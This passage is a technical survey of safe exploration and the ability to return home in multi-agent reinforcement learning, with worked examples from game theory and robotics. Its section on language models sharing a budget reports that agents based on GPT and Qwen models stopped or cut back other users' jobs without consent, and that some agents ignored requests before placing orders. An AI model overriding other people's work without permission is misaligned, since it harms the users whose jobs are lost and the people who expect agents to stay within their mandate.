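An agent can also learn about dangers from someone who already knows them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. The mentor does not have to be very good at the task, but Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

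*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask an advisor to act in its place. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. From time to time it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the advisor to act.

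The agent can thus learn that an action is safe without trying it, and it can outperform an advisor who rarely chooses the best action. If the planning horizon grows 16-fold, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows 8-fold, while the number of requests for help doubles. The method works only with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

In the real world, an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore assumes that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The paper shows that even under this assumption, an agent in general either keeps asking for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, including when the mentor could always avoid one. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a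 setting without catastrophes, both the rate of questions and the additional risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approach zero as the time horizon grows.

A later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the source of "Heaven or Hell", extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent asks for help whenever the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor has already recommended the action it is considering. Regret is measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven adds regret on every later step. The agent's average regret per step still approaches zero. This standard does not require a return to the starting state, so it allows the mentor to burn fuel or break eggs for good reason.

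This approach can require a lot of help. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, leaving constant factors aside, that is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and more than 500,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the similarity between states perfectly. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

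Help can also come after a mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that get stuck during training, for example because an arm has pushed an object off the table. The paper's algorithm learns to recognize and avoid such states, and asks a person to intervene if the robot enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. The robot cannot get the object back by itself, but a person nearby can undo the mistake, as with the can-collecting robot's flat battery.

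## How return depends on other agents' actions

An MDP represents other agents only as part of the environment. If a person picks up objects that a robot knocks off a table, for instance, the MDP may include this as a fixed probability that an object reappears on the table. This works if the person always reacts in the same way. But people and other robots make their own choices, and whether an agent can return to an earlier state may depend on those choices. A designer therefore has to make assumptions about how others will act before determining whether a return policy exists.

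### Stochastic games

A *stochastic game*, or Markov game, is an MDP with several agents. In each state, the agents choose their actions at the same time, and these actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has its own reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The theory of learning is most developed for these games. Turn-based games, such as Go, are a special case of stochastic games in which the waiting player's only action does nothing. A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each agent.

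If the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, as Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) point out in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*. Suppose a robot is waiting outside a door, and a second robot opens it with probability 0.3 on each step while the first waits. The waiting robot can treat the door as one that opens by chance. But to check whether it can return, it has to know this probability, or at least have a belief about it.

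Let V(s; π, ρ) be the probability that an agent gets home from state *s* if it follows policy π and the others follow ρ. The statement "a return policy exists" can mean three things.

| Condition | Probability that has to be at least δ |
|---|---|
| Cooperative return | the maximum of V(s; π, ρ) over both π and ρ |
| Return against known policies | the maximum over π, for the ρ that the others actually follow |
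| Worst-case return | the maximum over π of the minimum over ρ |

Under cooperative return, all the agents do whatever gets this one home. Under worst-case return, the agent has to commit to a policy that works whatever the others do, even if they join forces against it. The probability can only stay the same or fall from each row to the next. With a single agent there is no ρ, so the three conditions are the same. (In a game, the agent's state at the recall time also depends on the others' actions.)

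In a game, the temporal formula AG EF *home* expresses cooperative return. It requires that a path home always exists, whichever agents must act to produce it, so it does not separate these conditions. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) introduces a more specific logic, in which a formula describes what a named set of agents can ensure against all the others, including by choosing actions at random.

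### A gate with two keys

Suppose two robots have gone through a gate that closed behind them. Each robot has a left key and a right key, and both must turn a key at the same moment. If they turn matching keys, the gate opens and they can return. If they turn different keys, the gate locks permanently.

If the robots cooperate, they both turn the left key and get home with probability 1. If robot 1 knows that robot 2 always turns the left key, it does the same and also gets home with probability 1. But suppose robot 1 has to choose a policy that works whatever robot 2 does. If it turns the left key with probability *p* and robot 2 does so with probability *q*, the gate opens with probability

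pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

At p = 0.5 this probability is 0.5 for every *q*. If *p* is higher, a hostile robot 2 can always turn the right key, which reduces the probability to 1 − p. If *p* is lower, robot 2 can always turn the left key, which reduces it to p. Robot 1 therefore cannot guarantee a probability above 0.5.

| Robot 1's assumption about robot 2 | Best return probability | Safe at δ = 0.8? |
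|---|---|---|
| it cooperates | 1 | yes |
| it always turns the left key | 1 | yes |
| it turns the left key with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| it is equally likely to turn either key | 0.5 | no |
| it may do anything | 0.5 | no |

The gate and the robots are the same in every row, so whether going through the gate is safe depends only on the assumption about robot 2.

The problem resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's example with two exits, only one of which leads home. Robot 2's choice of key corresponds to which exit is open. For each key that robot 2 might turn, robot 1 has a key that gets it home, but this doesn't help unless robot 1 knows which of its own keys to turn.

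Better sensors could show an agent which exit is open, but they may not help the robots at the gate, because there may be nothing to observe until both have acted. Unlike that agent, though, the robots can remove the uncertainty by agreeing on a rule in advance. A rule such as "always turn the left key" has no drawback and raises the return probability from 0.5 to 1.

Without such a rule, cooperative return can fail even when both robots are trying to return. There are two perfect joint policies, one using the left keys and one using the right. If each robot plans separately and picks one of the two at random, they will choose differently half the time and lock the gate. So even when good joint policies exist and every robot is willing to follow one, they must all choose the same one to return reliably.

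A designer can avoid the extremes by including the other agents' policies in the belief. If robot 1 believes that robot 2 always turns the left key with probability 0.9 and always turns the right key with probability 0.1, robot 1 can turn the left key and get home with probability 0.9. The trip is then safe at δ = 0.8, although the worst-case probability of getting home is still 0.5.

### Learning against an opponent

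Theorists studying learning in stochastic games need an assumption about return for the same reason as in MDPs. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) consider a learner that plays a zero-sum game against an arbitrary opponent. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, but it sees the opponent's actions. The benchmark for its regret is the value of the game, the highest average reward it could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the rules.

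Suppose the opponent can lock the learner in a bad state. Early on, the learner does not know to avoid this state, so its regret can grow in proportion to time, as in "Heaven or Hell". Here, though, the opponent's choices make the bad state permanent.

Wei and colleagues rule this out with either of two assumptions, each of which involves a fixed number *D*:

1. Whatever stationary policies the two players follow, they get from any state to any other within *D* steps on average.
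2. For every stationary policy of the opponent, the learner has some policy that gets it from any given state to any other within *D* steps on average.

The first assumption corresponds to a recurrent MDP and the second to a communicating one. Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023) use the second in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* and describe such a game as communicating from the learner's point of view. The first assumption is much stronger, because it must hold even if both players try to stay where they are. The can-collecting robot violates it even without an opponent.

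Whether a state is a trap can also depend on what the other agent does. Suppose a robot works in a storeroom with one door, and a second robot can park in the doorway. If the second robot cooperates, every position is reachable from every other. If it parks there permanently, the first robot cannot leave. The second assumption excludes this game because at least one opponent policy traps the learner.

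The algorithm of Wei and colleagues, UCSG, is optimistic about the environment and pessimistic about the opponent. It keeps a set of games that are compatible with the data and finds the one in which the learner could guarantee the most. It then follows the policy that does best in this game against the worst possible opponent, until the number of times it has seen some combination of state and actions has doubled. With *S* states, *A* pairs of actions and *T* steps, the regret bounds are, apart from logarithmic factors,

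D³S⁵A + DS√(AT) under the first assumption, and

(DS²AT²)^(1/3) under the second.

Both bounds grow more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Once *T* is large enough that the first term of the first bound is negligible, running the algorithm 1,000 times longer multiplies the first bound by about 32 and the second by 100. But with ten states, four pairs of actions and D = 10 in both formulas, the first bound is lower than the second only after more than 100 billion steps.

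Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues later showed that the better rate does not require the stronger assumption. They prove a bound that grows with √T under the second assumption alone, for regret averaged over a prior distribution of games. The algorithm of Cravic and colleagues needs less computation and memory because it does not build a model of the game, but its expected regret grows with T^(2/3). Cravic and colleagues also explain that these papers do not use a more ambitious benchmark, such as the best reply to whatever the opponent is doing, because no algorithm can keep its regret against that benchmark growing more slowly than T.

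The second assumption implies worst-case return, even though it lets the learner choose its policy after the opponent's, as in return against known policies. A learner that picks every action with equal probability has some chance of making any move that another policy would make, so against each stationary opponent it has some chance of getting home from every state. If it keeps going, this one policy gets home with probability 1 against every stationary opponent. An opponent with a memory cannot prevent this either, because against a fixed policy it faces an ordinary MDP, in which memory does not improve its chance of keeping the learner away from home.

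In such a game, every exploring policy is δ-safe for every δ, even under the worst-case condition. The assumption therefore makes the return condition redundant, just as ergodicity does in an MDP. The gate example violates the assumption because the gate locks permanently if the agents turn different keys.

### Return with probability close to 1

If turning different keys merely left the gate shut, the robots could try again. Robot 1 could toss a coin each time to choose its key, and the gate would open with probability 0.5 on every attempt, whatever robot 2 did. It would open eventually with probability 1, after two attempts on average. But if robot 1 followed a deterministic policy that robot 2 knew, robot 2 could turn the other key every time and the gate would never open.

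The journal version of *Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), has a similar example in which one player throws snowballs at two windows and the other chooses which to stand behind. In this game, unlike in a known MDP, randomness can improve the chance of reaching a target. Removing the randomness from an exploring policy, as Moldovan and Abbeel do, is therefore risky, because a hostile agent could then predict the moves more easily.

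De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a target against every opponent:

- *Sure*: the player has a policy that always reaches it.
- *Almost sure*: the player has a policy that reaches it with probability 1.
- *Limit sure*: for every ε above zero, the player has a policy that reaches it with probability greater than 1 − ε.

In an MDP, the last two are equivalent. If an agent can get home with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it also has a policy that gets it home with probability 1. This does not always hold in a game where the players move at the same time.

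The counterexample is a game called "hide-or-run". A player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, while an opponent waits with a single snowball. In each round, the player either hides or runs, and the opponent either waits or throws. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player gets home. If the player hides while the opponent throws, the snowball is gone and the player can go home safely. If the player runs just as the opponent throws, the snowball hits and the player loses. If the player hides and the opponent waits, they play another round.

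Suppose the player runs with probability *p* in every round. The opponent can throw only once, and in that round the player is running with probability at most *p*. The player therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 for *p* = 0.01. But no policy guarantees a probability of 1. A player that never runs stays behind the hill forever if the opponent never throws. Any other policy has a first round in which the player might run, and an opponent who throws in that round has a chance of hitting the player.

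A return test at δ = 0.999 can thus succeed in a game where the test at δ = 1 fails, even though the environment is deterministic and all the risk comes from the two players' choices.

Greater certainty of returning also takes longer. If the opponent never throws, a player with p = 0.01 waits 100 rounds on average before running, and one with p = 0.001 waits 1,000. A deadline for the return therefore restricts the player more than it would in an MDP where the agent can reach home almost surely in a bounded expected time. A player that can count rounds could pick one of the next 50 at random and run in that round, which limits the risk to 2%. With only five rounds to choose from, the risk rises to 20%.

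For a known game, de Alfaro and colleagues give linear-time algorithms for finding the states from which return is sure, and quadratic-time algorithms for finding those from which it is almost sure or limit sure. These algorithms determine only whether the probability of return can reach or approach 1, and do not calculate values such as the 0.5 at the gate.

### Two safe robots and one charger

So far we have considered whether one agent can get home. A designer with several robots wants all of them back, and checking each one separately is not enough.

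Suppose two robots explore a site with a shared charger, which holds enough energy for one trip home. A robot that goes past a certain point cannot get back without charging. Each robot's planner assumes that the other robot will stay at the base. Under that assumption, its own robot can go past the point and return with probability 1, so each plan is safe at any δ. But if both robots carry out their plans, only one can recharge, and the probability that both return is zero. If each is equally likely to reach the charger first, each returns with probability 0.5.

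Both planners did the arithmetic correctly, but each relied on a policy that the other robot did not follow. The robot that charges first gets home, so it does nothing irreversible for itself. But it prevents the other robot from getting back, and its own return condition does not cover whether the other robot can return.

Correct assumptions about the other robot fix only part of this. Suppose each robot independently needs the charger at the recall time with probability 0.6, and both planners use that figure. Both robots need it with probability 0.36, in which case one of them, equally likely to be either, gets stranded. Each robot therefore has a return probability of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and is safe at δ = 0.8, but the probability that both get home is only 0.64. If the two risks were independent, it would be 0.82², or about 0.67. It is lower here because the shared charger never strands both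 robots in the same run, so the two 18% risks add up to 36%.

If the assumptions are correct, a designer can use Boole's inequality to limit the total risk of losing a robot. For ten robots, a return probability of at least 0.98 each keeps the risk of losing any of them to at most 20%. It is better here to plan for both robots together. If one stays at the base while the other is out, both return with certainty. Requiring return in the worst case also protects them, but it restricts them more than necessary. Since the other robot might always take the energy, neither may rely on the charger, so neither ever goes past the point where it would need the charger to return.

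Identical robots do well at the gate and badly at the charger, because two copies of the same deterministic program, given the same information, will turn the same key but will also both set out for the charger. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates how giving each agent a different number can help. It tested groups of nine language-model agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number in the prompt, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The shared number lowered the average, so the benefit came from giving the agents a way to choose differently. Agents based on Haiku made the same choice in all three conditions, so the numbers did not help them.

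*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. Whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. A designer can calculate this ratio before deployment, and for the charger it is one half.

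### Language models that share a budget

In a larger set of experiments, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five language models in 77 scenarios where several users draw on the same resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

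The setting closest to the charger is an overnight computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs, and the budget is too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces) and the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the highest achievable value.

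| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams scored lower, and the drop was especially closely associated with spending on jobs that never finished. This resembles two robots each using part of the energy when there was only enough for one to get home. But some of the causes had little to do with scarcity. For example, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

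Teams also did worse than the coordinator in the other three environments, which involved a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In the group-order environment, agents often placed an order before reading each other's messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this block, Opus 5 teams honored the request they had previously ignored in 73% of episodes, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. The check applies just before an agent makes its choice final, and a check at that point would also help at the gate.

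These results support the claim that agents who each act sensibly for their own user can produce a poor joint outcome. They are only indirect evidence about safe return, because the experiments have no home state and do not measure whether anyone could still undo the agents' actions. The coordinator has access to every user's request, so its advantage comes from both better information and unified control. The gap is also avoidable. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%.

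A good group score also does not mean that every member is safe. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, according to another language model that judged the transcripts. Within the same scenario, episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those without it. A designer who looked only at the total score would see an improvement even though some users had lost jobs they were counting on.

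### The freezing robot

Worst-case return has the advantage that the designer doesn't need to know the other agents' intentions. The main objection is that it can leave an agent with nothing it is allowed to do. In a busy corridor, people could always block a robot's way back, so a robot that must be able to return whatever they do can never leave its base.

Robots that avoid collisions have a similar problem in practice, which Trautman and Krause (2010) call the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. But a feasible path usually exists, because people make room for one another.

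*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze in a crowd even when it knows everyone's future path exactly, if it treats those paths as fixed. Each additional person takes up some of the floor, so a dense enough crowd leaves no gap. This can happen in sparse crowds too. If a few people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has to go around all of them, even if they would gladly let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

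The objection therefore also applies when the other agents are not hostile. A planner that perfectly predicts people's paths still does not satisfy the second condition, return against known policies, because a person's policy also includes how they would react if the robot moved toward them. A planner that knew the policy would know that they would step aside.

The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone will give way to whatever the robot does. Trautman warns that this would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's movements jointly. It starts with separate predictions for each person and the robot, and then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

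1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how far apart they try to stay and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, about 0.4 at distance *h* and close to 1 at three times that distance. Combinations in which people and robot all move aside a little thus become the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

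*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 test runs of this and other methods. At densities of nearly 0.8 people per square meter, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Assuming that nobody would make room was more cautious but did not make the robot safer, partly because sudden evasive moves are dangerous in a crowd.

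These experiments concern collisions, and the less successful planner assumed only that people would ignore the robot, not that they would try to trap it. The results are still evidence against worst-case return as a general rule, because a planner that allowed for hostile behavior would have even fewer paths to choose from. But they do not show that an agent can safely rely on cooperation everywhere. If somebody in the cafeteria does not step aside, the robot sees this while it still has room to turn, revises its prediction and goes around. At the gate, the robots learn whether they have cooperated only after they have turned their keys, so a designer needs a reason in advance to rely on the other robot, such as a record of its past behavior or a rule it must follow.

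## When the other agents learn and remember

A robot that waits for another robot to open a door can return only if the other robot keeps opening it. So far we have treated the other agents' policies as unknown but fixed. When those agents learn, their policies change, partly in response to what the first agent does, so a return policy that works now may fail later.

### A model that drifts

Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of moving from state *s* to s′ when the agent takes action *a* and the others take *b*. Let ρₜ(b | s) be the probability that the others take *b* at step *t*. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

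Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρₜ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over *b*. The joint probabilities P stay the same, but Pₜ changes whenever the others update their policies. Baumann and colleagues note that each agent typically knows nothing about how the others learn, so the same policy can bring it different rewards at different times even though the environment itself has not changed.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, the agent's belief covers only models with fixed transition probabilities, and none of these describes a partner that is learning. Suppose the second robot has opened the door on 30% of past steps, but now learns that this wastes its time and halves the probability after each step from now on. The waiting robot considers its return certain, because a door that opens with any fixed probability above zero will open eventually. But the door stays shut forever with probability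 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …, or about 0.51. The waiting robot makes the same error however it spreads its belief over fixed probabilities above zero.

A designer could instead spread the belief over the other agents' learning rules. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a difficulty that arises if every agent has such a belief. Alice's belief has to give some probability to Bob's actual strategy. But Bob's strategy depends on his belief about Alice's strategy, which depends on her belief about his.

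### Memory as part of the state

A learning agent changes its policy, but its learning rule can stay fixed. The rule determines the agent's next action from what it remembers, so if the state includes this memory, the transition probabilities no longer change over time and we have an MDP again. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last *M* rounds of a game as the state, because the number of complete histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Even a ten-round window has about a million possible states when two players have two actions each, since each round has four possible outcomes.

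If another agent remembers the whole history and the state includes that memory, every step produces a new state, just as it would if the state included a clock. No policy can then return home once the agent has acted. If the state leaves out the other agents' memories, a policy can appear to return home even though those memories have changed.

### The price of one defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's points first and its partner's second.

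| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they play 100 rounds. Nothing physical changes between rounds, so the game has only one physical state. The agent is always at home, so every policy is δ-safe for every δ.

Now suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever, a strategy known as *grim trigger*. An agent that defects in the first round gets 5 points, and the best it can do afterwards is to defect in the other 99 rounds for 1 point each. Its total is 104 points, 196 fewer than the 300 it would get from steady cooperation. In a game of *n* rounds the loss is 2*n* − 4 points, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

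A partner that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent defects only in the first round, it gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 in each of the remaining 98 rounds. Its total is 299, one point less than if it had always cooperated, and the difference would still be one point in a longer game.

The payoffs and the physical state are the same in both games. The agent can undo the defection only if its partner forgives.

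The δ-safe condition handles this correctly if the state includes what the partner's rule depends on. For grim trigger, this is only whether the agent has ever defected, and the state "has defected" is a trap. For tit-for-tat, it is the agent's last move, which the agent can change in one round. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner plays grim trigger and otherwise expects tit-for-tat, its return probability after a defection is 0.8, so the condition forbids defecting at δ = 0.9. But the agent can only find out which partner it has by defecting, as in "Heaven or Hell".

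Whether cooperation recovers after a mistake also depends on the agent's own strategy. If both players follow tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, each copies the other's last move, and they take turns defecting from then on. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Either player could end the cycle by forgiving one defection and cooperating.

### Recovering reward instead of states

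*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) requires the agent to regain its reward, but not to revisit any state. It calls an environment *recoverable* if, whatever the agent has done so far, some policy still achieves the best possible long-run average reward (strictly, the upper limit of the average). Tit-for-tat is recoverable, but grim trigger is not, because one defection lowers the best average from 3 to 1.

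Ryabko and Hutter's stricter condition, *value-stability*, also requires fast recovery. An agent that acts badly for *k* steps and then learns everything about the environment must be able to catch up with one that acted optimally all along, except for a loss that grows more slowly than *k*. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable set of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. Ergodic MDPs are value-stable, so the condition extends the idea behind ergodicity to environments whose responses can depend on the distant past. Baumann and colleagues similarly observe that an agent doesn't need access to every state if it can always return to the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting.

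The speed of recovery matters because a partner may take longer to forgive the more often the agent has defected. Suppose a partner answers *k* defections by defecting until the agent has cooperated *k* times. The agent loses 3*k* points while restoring cooperation. This loss grows with *k*, so the environment is recoverable but not value-stable.

*Fictitious play*, a classic learning rule, behaves in much the same way. A player using it chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. One example is the version of the two-key gate where turning different keys merely leaves it shut. If robot 1 has turned the left key 1,000 times and then switches to the right, a robot 2 that follows fictitious play will keep turning the left key for about another 1,000 rounds. Robot 2 always adapts eventually, but the delay grows with the length of the history.

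Loftin and Oliehoek prove that a learning algorithm can fail even when it can eventually recover from any mistake. They consider partners whose long-run response to any fixed action is the same whatever happened before, so no early mistake does permanent harm. In some games, every learning algorithm has a partner of this kind against which it does worse in the long run than the best fixed action. If the players have *N* actions and earn one point whenever they match, such a partner can make the learner fall short by at least roughly ½((*N* − 2)/*N*)² points per round. This is about 0.06 points for three actions and 0.32 for ten. The partner keeps lengthening the time the learner must stick to one action before the response settles, so the learner never finds out what each action is worth in the long run.

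In a finite MDP where every state is reachable from every other, the agent can always return to a state it has left, and there is a fixed limit on the average number of steps this takes. A partner with unlimited memory removes that limit.

Loftin and Oliehoek grant that grim trigger, in which a partner never forgives, may seem unrealistic between cooperating agents. But they consider it reasonable to expect an agent to switch to a cautious, inferior strategy if its partner behaves unexpectedly at first. The objection that such partners are artificial also has less force against fictitious play, which was not designed to frustrate other agents.

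### Regret that includes the others' reactions

Ordinary (external) regret compares a learner's loss with the loss a different action would have brought against the moves the others actually made. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that this comparison loses its meaning when the others react, because it keeps their moves fixed even though a different action might have changed them. They instead define *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played the alternative from the start.

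Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round *t* after the learner has taken actions x₁ to xₜ. Relative to a constant action *y*, the two measures are

ordinary regret = Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)],

policy regret = Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y)].

In both cases, *y* is the constant action that makes the regret largest, and for a learner that chooses at random we take the average. For the prisoner's dilemma, the figures are the same whether the partner plays grim trigger or tit-for-tat:

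| Agent's behavior | Points in 100 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

An agent that always defects has no ordinary regret because defecting was the best reply to every move its partner made. An agent that always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 200 because it could have earned 5 points instead of 3 in each round by defecting, if its partner had not reacted.

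No learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent knows the learner's algorithm and picks an action that the algorithm has some chance of choosing first. If the learner chooses that action first, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it suffers no loss. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to time, while ordinary regret is zero because no later action could have changed the loss.

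Learning is possible if the loss depends only on the learner's current action and its previous *m* actions. The learner divides time into blocks and repeats one action throughout each. Once it has repeated the action *m* times, earlier blocks no longer affect the loss, so the losses in the rest of the block are the same as if the learner had always played that action. Over *T* rounds, this turns an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows with √*T* into one whose policy regret grows with *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best block length is 100. Arora and colleagues remark that bounded memory serves the same purpose as the rapid recovery that Ryabko and Hutter require.

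### Opponents that a learner can adapt to

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to stochastic games. The game runs for *T* episodes of *H* steps, and every episode starts in the same state. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's current and earlier policies.

| Opponent | Policy regret in the worst case |
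|---|---|
| unlimited memory | proportional to *T* |
| bounded memory, changing response rule | at least √*T* times a factor that can be exponential in *H* |
| bounded memory, fixed rule | proportional to *T* until the learner has tried about as many episodes as it has policies |
| bounded memory, fixed rule, consistent responses | at most √*T*, times factors that depend on the game |

With unlimited memory, the opponent can punish the learner forever for its policy in the first episode. An opponent that remembers nothing is still a problem if its response rule changes. With 20 states, 20 steps and two actions, the lower bound is about √(2²⁰*T*), ignoring constants, where *T* is the number of episodes. This falls below *T* only after about a million episodes.

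An opponent with a fixed rule can still force the learner to guess which policy will get a favorable response. In the proof, one policy gets that response and all the others get the same unfavorable one, so the learner can't use what it has seen to choose which policy to try next. Even a game with four states, five steps and two actions has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora exclude such opponents by requiring *consistency*, which means that the opponent's response in a given state and step depends only on how the learner acts there. In the small game, a learner facing a consistent opponent that reacts only to the learner's current policy has to learn 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 responses instead of a million. If the opponent also remembers earlier policies, the learner should switch policies rarely, because it has to wait after each switch for the opponent to forget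 the old ones.

One argument is that a self-interested opponent would be consistent, since arbitrary responses earn it nothing. This is only partly convincing, because an opponent that plans ahead also cares about what the learner will do elsewhere. For example, an opposing robot may decide whether to go through a door based on whether the learner will be occupying the charger behind it, even if the learner always does the same thing at the door.

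Together, these assumptions serve the purpose that ergodicity serves in an MDP. Restarting every episode from the same state undoes physical damage, so only the opponent's memory carries over, and bounded memory makes that temporary too. Without restarts, even an opponent with no memory could park in the storeroom doorway forever. Wei, Hong and Lu's assumptions exclude such cases. Consistency resembles the Markov property more closely than it resembles ergodicity. In an MDP, what an agent learns about an action in one state remains true whatever policy it follows elsewhere, and consistency extends this to the opponent's responses.

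*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) relaxes the requirement that opponents forget. The influence of past policies may fade gradually instead of ending after *m* episodes, but the opponent's response must change smoothly with the learner's policy. Under these conditions, a learner that sees only part of the state can achieve regret of order √*T*. If the influence of past policies shrinks by a factor γ per episode, the learner repeats each new policy for about log(2*T*)/(1 − γ) episodes before it uses the data. For *T* = 10,000, that is about 100 episodes at γ = 0.9 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Opponents whose response rules change over time remain an open problem.

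*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) compared a learner only with constant actions. Liu and colleagues want to compare it with strategies that react to the other player, such as tit-for-tat. They prove that regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the opponent's recall is imperfect. A short memory is not sufficient, because players can carry information forward through their own actions. For example, a partner might remember only the previous round and cooperate only if both players cooperated in it. If the agent defects once, the partner defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. The earlier results avoid this problem by letting the opponent's response depend only on the learner's behavior.

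Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older rounds to decay exponentially. Given the last *L* rounds, earlier rounds may change the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)). With γ = 0.5 and *L* = 3, that is a change of at most about 7%. An opponent that ever cooperates therefore has some chance of cooperating after any history. If all players meet the condition and keep their strategies fixed, the long-run average does not depend on how the game began, much as in an MDP where every policy leads to the same recurrent class. Strict tit-for-tat violates the condition because it never cooperates right after a defection, but a version that makes the opposite move one time in ten satisfies it with γ = 0.9.

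### Is mutual defection a trap?

Akbir claims in *Why multi-agent safety is important* that when learning agents collapse into mutual defection, that state is "often absorbing". The claim is about agents that learn by gradient descent, adjusting their policies in small steps toward higher reward. The essay refers to experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games, but gives no figures for how often agents get stuck.

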